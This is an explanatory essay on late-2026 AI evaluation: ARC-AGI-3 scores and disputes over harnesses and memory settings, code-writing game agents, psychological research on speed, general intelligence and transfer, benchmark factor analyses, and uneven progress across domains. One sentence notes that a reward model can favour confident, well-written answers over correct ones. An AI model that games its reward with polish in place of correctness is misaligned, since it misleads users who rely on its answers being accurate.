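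| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

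The Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists the near-perfect scores of the last three models, and Faisal reports their December scores with the Standard harness. Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the other one.

Models that do well on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 can still do poorly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

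ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median covers only people who finished the level, which makes it a fairly demanding standard. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even in games they solved. It now finds that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands the rules.

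Astra was efficient with moves but expensive to run. The run in which it scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world, and it does not call Astra AGI.

### What the harness lets a model remember

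ARC Prize originally opposed using special harnesses for official scores, because a high score might reflect the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. It had commissioned researchers to develop harnesses around three public games, and then tested them on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% either way. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize also released a "harness" that gets 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

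OpenAI raised a different objection in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company's researchers examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found that it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. They blamed much of this on the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so the limit left room for at most about 40 pictures.

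OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

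ARC Prize replied that its scores use the same set-up for every company, without provider-specific settings, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

Other developers scored much higher on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema that makes a model write out each game's rules as a program. It scored 98.98% with Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a run scored below 80% on a game, the team repeated the game with a stronger model or setting and counted the better result in these figures.

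The comparisons in this dispute answer different questions:

| Comparison | Games | What changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, without and with the Duke harness | One public game | Tools and strategy, developed around public games | 0% → 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness and OpenAI's settings | 25 public | What the model remembers | 13.3% → 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness and Schema | 25 public | Memory, method of play and second attempts | 13.3% → 95.4% |
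| GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning, Standard and Adapter | 55 private | What the model remembers | 62.7% → 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both Standard | 55 private | The model | 7.8% → 62.7% |

The comparison that spread most widely in September, Sol's 7.8% against Astra's 99.9%, mixes a change of model with a change of harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's early coverage made this mistake. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, quotes an ARC Prize estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% with the kind of harness Astra used. If that is right, Astra was a large improvement with either harness.

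OpenAI has the better argument about memory. Its two settings contain no hints about the games, and the human testers didn't forget their own reasoning after every move. But the Standard harness is a useful test of whether a model can tell what is worth writing down, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to pass it. ARC Prize's objection remains strong against harnesses built around the public games, since those games are easier than the private ones and developers can study them in advance.

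Astra's results at different reasoning settings also show how memory can replace computation. With the Standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum, while the cost of the run fell from about $38,000 to $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". On games it solved with both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times faster with the Adapter and used 49% fewer tokens. With the Standard harness, the model probably used much of its extra reasoning to rediscover what it had already worked out.

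### Writing the rules as a program

Many successful agents treat a game as a programming problem. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its current theory of the game as Python code. In the invented game with the orange wall, this method might work as follows:

1. The agent groups the coloured cells into objects: a square, a ring, a wall, a white cell and a bar.
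2. It writes a function that takes the current positions and an action, and predicts the next picture. The first version treats every wall as solid.
3. It runs the function on all the moves it has made so far and compares the predictions with the real pictures.
4. It touches the ring and then tries the wall. The program predicts that the square will stop, but the square passes through, so the agent adds a rule about matching colours.
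5. Once the program reproduces every move so far, the agent searches inside it for a way to reach the white cell. It then plays that route in the real game, checking each picture against the prediction.

Calculation speed becomes useful in step 5. Four direction keys allow about a million different sequences of ten moves, which a program can check in seconds. None of these simulated moves count towards the score. Unlike AlphaZero, the agent has to write its own simulator. If it has misunderstood the wall, the search will find a wrong route, however fast it runs.

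GPT-6 Astra developed similar methods when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way around, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize credits the result to the model and its tools together. Without a code tool, Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn number, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player is facing.

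Writing down a rule does not help much if the agent never checks it. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) describes a language model that stated the rules of a game but did not test them.

Step 1 may be harder for a model than it looks to a person, who sees shapes at a glance. The model may receive the picture as a list of thousands of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception rather than planning determines results on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had concluded the opposite from Opus 4.6's 97.1% with the Duke harness, since the model received the pictures in the same format. But that harness also let the model run Python code on its record of the game, which may have helped it find the objects. The experiment shows that the format doesn't make the games impossible, but it doesn't show that perception is easy.

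The 2026 contest tested such agents on private games. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs won the first interim prize in June with "The Duck", a small open model that played by writing and running Python. It also won the final contest, with 72.56%. Frieder reports that an agent that tests its ideas with short series of moves scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, and does not train its weights on the test games. The whole system had nine hours on one graphics chip. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

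Alexis Fox and colleagues, who had also built the Duke harness, won first prize for the best paper. Their approach gives a model the complete history of what it saw and did, and lets it search that history with code.

### Other unfamiliar games

Developers can also train a model for this kind of game. ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones and tries to discount scores from systems trained on imitations, but it can't inspect the training data of a commercial model. Games from another source provide a partial check.

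Guanghan Ning runs Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though the results can't establish what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. He also suggested that the game with common mechanics may not be a good test of novelty.

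*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, February 2026) reported a larger comparison using ordinary video games, before any of the big improvements on ARC-AGI-3. Its 100 games were simplified versions of popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and corrected with help from people who played them. In the comparison, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes per game, and seven AI models each played all 100 games three times.

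Unlike players of ARC-AGI-3, the models received a description of each game. They were too slow to play in real time, so the game paused every second while they chose five groups of moves, one for each fifth of the next second. The models could also keep notes between turns. The best model still reached 8.5% of the median human score, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people to play the same two minutes of game time.

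The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down more than they would an ordinary average. For instance, a model that got 25% of the human score on 65 games and 1% on the other 35 would have an ordinary average of 16.6% but a geometric mean of about 8%. The real scores followed a similar pattern. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 of the games and scored between 10% and 30% of the human median on most of the others. They beat the human median on a few easy games where a simple strategy was enough.

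Three people had rated how much each game depended on seven abilities. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves. The pauses gave the models time to think, but they had to commit to a full second of moves before seeing the result, which may have lowered their scores in games that need quick reactions. The seven models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are all well behind the models that now score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Their results show where AI stood at the beginning of 2026 and can't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do on the same games.

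## Speed, intelligence and transfer in people

People differ in how quickly they process information, how well they reason and how much they carry over from one skill to another. Psychologists have studied these differences for more than a century, so we can use their research to check whether faster people are also more intelligent.

### One number for many tests

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman described tests of 123 people, including children from a village school and boys from an exclusive preparatory school. They judged which of two notes was higher, which of two cards was darker or which of two weights was heavier. Spearman compared the results with estimates of their intelligence, such as their rank in school examinations. People who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others.

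Later researchers found the same pattern with many other tests and populations. They call it the *positive manifold*, because nearly all the correlations between tests are positive. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.) The simplest way to summarise the pattern has four steps:

1. Put all the tests on the same scale, with the same average and the same spread.
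2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person.
4. Calculate how much of the total variation in scores this sum accounts for.

The weighted sum is the *general factor*, or *g*. If there are *p* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, all the weights are equal and the last step becomes:

share of variation = (1 + (p − 1) × r) ÷ p

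With ten unrelated tests, the largest factor explains only 10% of the variance in scores. If each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.4, it explains 46%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives 40% to 60% as the typical range for people, and reports correlations above 0.95 between the general factors from different sets of tests.

The calculation works on any table of scores, including AI models' benchmark results, but it doesn't explain why the scores are correlated. A cost-of-living index similarly summarises changes in food prices and rent without causing them. The general factor could likewise summarise many separate abilities, or it could reflect a single capacity that affects every test.

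### Three explanations of the general factor

Spearman thought there was a single capacity, a kind of mental energy. Others have proposed mental speed or working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A single capacity would easily explain the correlations, but *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* objects that a century of research has produced no agreement on what it is or how it works in the brain.

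A second explanation is that different tests use some of the same mental processes. Suppose there are nine independent processes, and a person's score on a test is the sum of their scores on the processes it uses. If one test uses processes 1 to 6 and another uses 4 to 9, they share three of their six processes, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. A whole set of tests can be correlated in this way even if no process affects all of them. *Process overlap theory* is a recent version of this idea. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that, according to this theory, tests draw on general processes more often than on specialised ones.

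The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck criticised an earlier version of the overlap theory. They pointed out that repeating digits forwards seems to need much the same processes as repeating them backwards, yet scores on the two tasks are often only modestly correlated. Some tests that look unrelated are highly correlated.

The third explanation, *mutualism*, is that abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested this with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests again about a year and a half later. Those who started with higher vocabulary scores gained more in reasoning, and those who started with higher reasoning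 scores gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a single general factor did. But nobody was assigned to learn more words, so another influence, such as a stimulating home, could have contributed to both gains.

All three explanations could be partly right. Only the first requires a single cause behind every score, so a general factor does not prove that people have one general-purpose mental process that could run faster.

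### How strongly speed and intelligence are related

Researchers usually measure mental speed with tasks so easy that nearly everyone gets them right, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found that faster people tend to have higher intelligence scores. For some measures, the relationship was stronger when the speed task was more complex.

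Schubert (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*, combined data from 3,767 people and separated each person's fastest, average and slowest responses. In another common measure, *inspection time*, two lines appear briefly before another image covers them, and the person says which was longer. The score is the shortest display time at which the person is still right about 70% of the time, so it doesn't depend on how fast they press a button. Anderson (2017), in *Binet's Error*, puts the correlation between inspection time and IQ at around 0.5.

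Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for statistically. The last column is calculated on the assumption that both measures follow a bell curve.

| Speed measure | Correlation with intelligence | Variation accounted for | How often the faster of two people has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest responses | 0.18 | 3% | 56% |
| Average responses | 0.28 | 8% | 59% |
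| Slowest responses | 0.33 | 11% | 61% |
| Inspection time | about 0.5 | 25% | 67% |

(The correlations are actually negative, because shorter times go with higher scores.) With a correlation of 0.28, someone whose average response time is shorter than that of about 84% of people would have an expected IQ only four points above average. Even inspection time leaves three-quarters of the variation in intelligence unexplained.

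Some of the relationship may arise because many intelligence tests have a time limit. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* cites evidence that a score on a timed reasoning test combines reasoning ability with processing speed. But mental speed also correlates with scores on untimed tests, so time limits can't be the whole explanation.

### Does speed cause intelligence?

Jensen argued that speed in very simple mental operations contributes to the general factor. Speed might help because information in working memory fades, and a faster thinker can combine two facts before losing one of them. Anderson compares people in this theory to computers running the same program on processors of different speeds. If everyone uses the same method for each task, people who process information faster will finish every task sooner.

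The comparison depends on people using the same method. Critics of the theory doubt this even for simple reaction tasks, where people must decide how fast they can go without making too many mistakes. A person who controls attention well may respond faster without having a faster "processor". The assumption is much less plausible for a person and a chess program, which may use completely different methods.

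Schubert's results may be compatible with the speed theory, even though they show that a person's fastest responses are the weakest guide to intelligence. Lapses of attention could explain why the slowest responses are a better guide, but so could a different kind of speed. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* considers the possibility that people differ in *drift rate*, the rate at which they gather evidence for a decision. A low drift rate lengthens slow responses more than fast ones.

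An experiment can test cause and effect more directly. In a double-blind trial, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (*Faster, but not smarter*, 2018) gave people nicotine through the skin to speed up their information processing. The participants became faster but did no better on tests of mental ability. This is evidence against an immediate effect of speed on intelligence, but it can't rule out that a child who processes information faster learns more over many years.

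Anderson believes that speed helps explain why people of the same age differ in intelligence. But he thinks children get better at reasoning as they grow up mainly because they gain more control over their attention and responses, not because they think faster. In children, inspection time is more closely related to IQ, which compares a child with others of the same age, while reaction time is more closely related to *mental age*, the age at which a child's test score would be average.

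### Calculating prodigies and calendar savants

In 1980 Shakuntala Devi, an Indian performer known as the "human computer", multiplied two 13-digit numbers in her head in 28 seconds. The numbers were 7,686,369,774,870 and 2,465,099,745,779, according to the South China Morning Post's *Human computer sums up rare talent*. Jensen tested her in 1988. Riot IQ's *Who Was Shakuntala Devi?* reports that her basic processing speed was in the normal range and that Jensen attributed her fast calculation to automatic retrieval from memory. Nobody has published a verified IQ score for her.

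Prodigies can also save time by using better methods. To multiply 97 by 103, someone can notice that the numbers are 3 below and 3 above 100, and subtract 3² from 100² to get 9,991. Stored facts and shortcuts like this reduce the number of steps, much as the schoolbook formula let an old machine add a trillion numbers faster than a modern one.

*Calendar savants* can name the day of the week for a given date. Many are autistic, and many have difficulty with other mental tasks. Kennedy and Squire, in *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, tested a boy, DG, and a man in his thirties, RN, on more than 1,500 dates each. In the years they knew best, DG was right 82% of the time and RN 78%, and they took about five seconds per answer.

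Their skill covered only certain years, whereas a formula for weekdays would work for any year. RN's accuracy fell to 16.5% for 2008 to 2020, compared with about 14% for guessing. Kennedy and Squire suggest that both had memorised calendars. There are only 14 calendars to learn, because 1 January can fall on any of seven days and the year may or may not be a leap year.

The two savants differed in how flexibly they could use this knowledge. The researchers told them the weekdays of two dates in the same year and asked about other dates in that year. DG answered 78 of 79 questions correctly, and RN answered 11 of 60. DG later lost interest in calendars and started memorising road maps and the weather in various cities.

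Other savants use different methods. Some know that the calendar normally repeats every 28 years and use this to convert a distant year into a familiar one. A savant known as FC, described in *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*, thinks of the days as musical notes, with C for Monday and D for Tuesday.

Some calendar calculators can also apply their skill to new problems. Pring and Hermelin (2002), in *Numbers and Letters*, tested Peter, an autistic man who made no mistakes with dates across about 300 years. They showed him the alphabet written out five times, with the letters numbered from 1 to 130, then took it away and asked which letter went with a number such as 67. (Subtracting two alphabets of 26 leaves 15, so the answer is O.) A professor of mathematics was faster but made some initial errors on the new tasks, while Peter made none. Peter could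 also calculate square roots, but he could not understand arithmetic problems put in everyday words. He scored 108 on a test of reasoning with patterns and 78 on a vocabulary test. The average on both is 100.

*Calendrical calculation and intelligence* studied ten calendar savants with IQs from 50 to 97 and found that those with higher IQs were more accurate. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that calendar calculation isn't completely separate from general intelligence.

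People without a special talent can quickly learn part of calendar calculation. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018) spent about 35 minutes teaching 58 people some rules for the calendar of 2015. One rule was that the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month fall on the same weekday. Participants who were neither autistic nor savants then got about 77% of the questions right. Autistic participants with other savant skills, but no experience of calendar calculation, got about 74% and took longer to answer. The researchers think that these savants may work more carefully, and that obsessive practice helps savants develop their skills.

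Fast calculation can also accompany very high general ability. According to *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, the mathematicians Alexander Aitken and John Conway both had calendar skills. In people, speed and general ability are related, but neither guarantees the other. Devi's basic processing speed was ordinary, Peter calculated quickly and accurately but couldn't solve worded problems, and many intelligent people are slow at mental arithmetic.

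### How far practice carries over

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested the idea that the mind works like a muscle, so that practising one demanding skill strengthens many others. Participants practised marking certain words on printed pages, such as every word that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after this training, they took tests with other letters or kinds of words.

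One participant, W., practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes. He became 30% faster and cut his errors from 22 to 11. But when he marked other parts of speech, he was only 4% faster than before, and his errors rose from 15 to 50. In the letter tests, accuracy improved most when the new pair of letters included one he had practised and the page had the same layout. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that training carries over when two tasks share particular elements, such as looking for an *s*.

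The researchers called their own experiments rough, and few people took part. The experiments measured how well people performed the new tasks, not how quickly they could learn them. Practice might help someone learn a related skill faster without improving their first attempt at it.

Similar disagreements continue over chess, music and working-memory training. Chess masters and professional musicians have above-average intelligence as a group, but this may be because intelligent people are more likely to take up these activities and succeed. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined studies in which children received lessons or training and then took tests of school performance and mental abilities. The average benefits were small to moderate, but they were smaller in better-designed studies, such as those in which the comparison group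 also did something new and interesting. This suggests that excitement or extra attention explained some of the gains. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer is rare.

Other researchers think a small effect is real. In *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (2015), Jacky Au and colleagues combined 20 studies of a working-memory exercise in which people watch a series of items and say whether each one matches the item a certain number of places earlier. The average improvement in reasoning was equivalent to three or four IQ points. Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme replied that the benefit almost disappeared when the comparison group also had an activity, and Au's team disputed their analysis. In *Near and Far Transfer: Is Music Special?* (2022), Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann used data that Sala and Gobet had collected to defend a small benefit from music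 lessons.

### What a year of school adds

Schooling has a larger effect on test scores. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. More intelligent children tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of schooling. The researchers used three kinds of study that reduce this problem.

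| Comparison | Gain per extra year of schooling |
|---|---|
| People who left school at different ages, allowing for their scores on an earlier test | about 1 IQ point |
| People who went to school before and after a law required them to stay longer | about 2 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for a school year | about 5 IQ points |

The three methods have different weaknesses and cover different ages, so there is no single correct figure. But all of them indicate that education raises scores, and the gains appeared across several broad kinds of mental ability.

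This is consistent with the evidence on chess and music. A year of school provides hundreds of hours of practice in reading, mathematics, following instructions and many other things, some of which intelligence tests use directly. A chess course covers one game for a few dozen hours. School therefore shares many more elements with the tests, in Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, than a chess course does.

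Higher scores on many tests do not prove that the general factor has increased. In *Is Education Associated with Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (2015), Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary analysed the scores of 1,091 people who had taken intelligence tests at age 11 and again at about 70. The results best fitted the explanation that education improves particular skills directly, rather than by raising general ability.

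## How evenly AI ability spreads across domains

Researchers have run Spearman's kind of analysis on AI models, using benchmarks in place of mental tests. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and this pattern is stronger than it is in people.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as arithmetic, law, medicine, history and common sense. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and a smaller factor linked the tests of knowledge and reading.

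AI benchmark scores correlate more strongly than people's test scores partly because the benchmarks are longer. They often have hundreds or thousands of questions, so luck affects the total less than it does in a short test for people. Among the six shortest benchmarks, with about 50 questions or fewer each, the average correlation was 0.63.

Later studies found even larger shares. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used published results for 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations in *One Capability or Many?*, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. By comparison, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* had complete scores for only 19 models.

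| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies used different methods, so the shares aren't strictly comparable. With 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the simple formula for the general factor gives 75%. The 66% figure is lower because its method assigns some of the shared variation to the knowledge-and-reading factor. The choice of tests and method can also change the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors among 29 models and 27 tasks.

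*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also examines whether the general factor has weakened. On a set of four tests, its share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later models, released after reasoning models had arrived. The paper attributes the decline to developers beginning to specialise.

Four models are too few to support that conclusion. The paper randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period, which destroys any real relationship between the tests. One in 20 shuffles still gave a share of 64% or more, and chance could produce such a share even more easily with four models.

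The paper also argues that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. Removing the general factor from a set of five tests left correlations that were mostly negative and averaged −0.24. But when all five tests count about equally, the average would be about −0.25 even without any trade-off between abilities. Removing the factor is then much like subtracting a model's average from each of its scores, and a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another.

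### Rising together without a shared ability

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, each trained on more law texts and more chemistry texts than the last. Suppose also that texts on each subject improve only that subject's score, so nothing transfers between law and chemistry.

| Model | Law score | Chemistry score | Law, relative to its trend | Chemistry, relative to its trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
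| 2023 | 25 | 18 | +5 | −2 |
| 2024 | 35 | 46 | −5 | +6 |
| 2025 | 55 | 54 | −5 | −6 |
| 2026 | 85 | 82 | +5 | +2 |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.96, and a single factor accounts for 98% of the variation. They rise together because the developer bought more of both kinds of text every year, not because the models have an ability that both subjects share. The trend, which is the straight line that best fits the scores, rises by 20 points a year in each subject. The last two columns remove this trend, and the correlation between them is exactly zero.

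Several studies have made similar adjustments to real scores, and much of the general factor survived. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removing the time trend reduced the factor's share from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's study, the share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. However, the uncertainty is large enough that the true effect of the adjustment could be zero.

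Model size may also raise many scores at once. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjustment for the number of weights.

None of these adjustments can show whether the models share an ability. If newer models were better at learning any subject, removing the time trend would remove some of that improvement too. Two models released on the same day may also differ because one developer could afford more data in every subject, and adjusting for the date would not remove that difference.

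Zhu tried to predict models' scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional tasks and customer service. Release date and other basic facts about a model explained 46% of the variation. Its average score on the other benchmarks explained 77%, and three separate factors explained 81%. A single index is therefore very useful to a buyer ranking models, although it misses some of their differences.

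### What a general factor leaves out

A general factor measures whether the same models lead on different tests, not whether any model is equally good at everything. If every model in the example lost 15 points in chemistry, the correlation would still be 0.96, because correlations don't depend on the average score on each test. All the models could therefore be excellent at law and poor at chemistry without weakening the general factor.

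The factor also depends on which tests go into it. All 12 of Ilić and Gignac's tests were in text, and the researchers acknowledge that none was a good measure of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. They leave open whether the models showed intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skills acquired in training. None of these studies included physical work, so we can't tell from them whether a model that leads in programming could also control a robot that folds laundry.

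Haznitrama and colleagues gave some models tests that psychologists use with people. In one, a matrix puzzle, the solver sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and works out what belongs in the gap. The models' scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks, but the comparison covered at most ten models, so the true correlation could be much higher. A combined score from all the researchers' tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard benchmarks.

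The same study found that models and people struggle with different versions of a task. People in an earlier study solved 81% of the picture puzzles, while nine people who tried a version using letters and symbols solved about 44%. The models generally did better with text. In another test, the player searches boxes for a hidden token and must avoid boxes already known to be empty. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers added a text description to the picture, though the text added no information. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so the size of this gap is out of date.

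Most important for general ability, a factor analysis of final scores can't separate fast learners from slow ones, because the scores don't show how much practice each model needed. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give the models a new subject and measure how their scores rise with practice, much as ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game.

### Strengths and gaps in late 2026

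Mathematics provides some of the strongest evidence that AI can do more than repeat what it has practised. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof contains a completely new construction. That month OpenAI also released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory in particle physics, is mathematically well defined. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November.

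These problems come from different areas of mathematics, and nobody could have trained a model on their solutions. But for all of them, a computer program can check every step of a fully formal proof, so an AI system can try many ideas and discard those that fail.

Software has the same advantage, because a program can test the code. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of AI ability, the *time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, its time horizon is two hours, however long the model itself takes.

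The research organisation METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people often read these results as a forecast for office work in general, although the tasks are mostly about software. A model that can do three days' work on a database may not be able to handle a contract negotiation of the same length.

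Forecasting draws on a much wider range of subjects. The forecasting site Metaculus asks people and AI systems to predict things such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In spring 2026, it compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI entries on 99 questions.

A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points per question. In spring 2026 the gap was close to zero. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for questions from May to August, which is a statistical tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a separate test against people with outstanding forecasting records.

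Rankings in open contests need more careful interpretation. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an AI entry came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. But many participants answered only a few questions, and 33rd place is below the middle among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters. AI systems took the top two places in the Cup in September.

Models do much worse at judging research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better idea in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

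With only 92 pairs, chance can easily move a score by ten percentage points. Random guessing would match the experts on at least 55 pairs (60%) about one time in 25. The human score of 77% also suggests that people often disagree about which proposal is better. The test can't establish that newer models have become worse judges, but it gives no sign that their progress in mathematics and programming has improved their judgment.

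### Is the gap widening?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). A plausible reason for such a gap is that a program can mark millions of solutions to mathematics problems overnight, which gives a model a huge amount of practice. Judging a research proposal may require an expert's opinion, and finding out whether the expert was right can take years of work.

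Proofs and research proposals fit this explanation well, but forecasting complicates it. Forecasting seems open-ended because it involves weighing incomplete evidence and deciding what matters, yet forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known. Progress in forecasting suggests that models can improve at tasks requiring judgement when the results can be clearly scored. It doesn't show that they would improve as quickly at tasks without a clear score.

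Developers can also train a model to score open-ended work. Yin and colleagues used a reward model, trained on human preferences, to improve a small model's conversation. Unlike a proof checker, though, a reward model can favor confident, well-written answers over correct ones, because the people whose preferences it learned from may do the same.

The evidence for a gap in late 2026 is stronger than the evidence that it is widening. To show that it is widening, researchers would need to measure both kinds of task over time on a common scale. Time horizons are in hours, while *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, so nobody can directly compare rates of improvement on the two. METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

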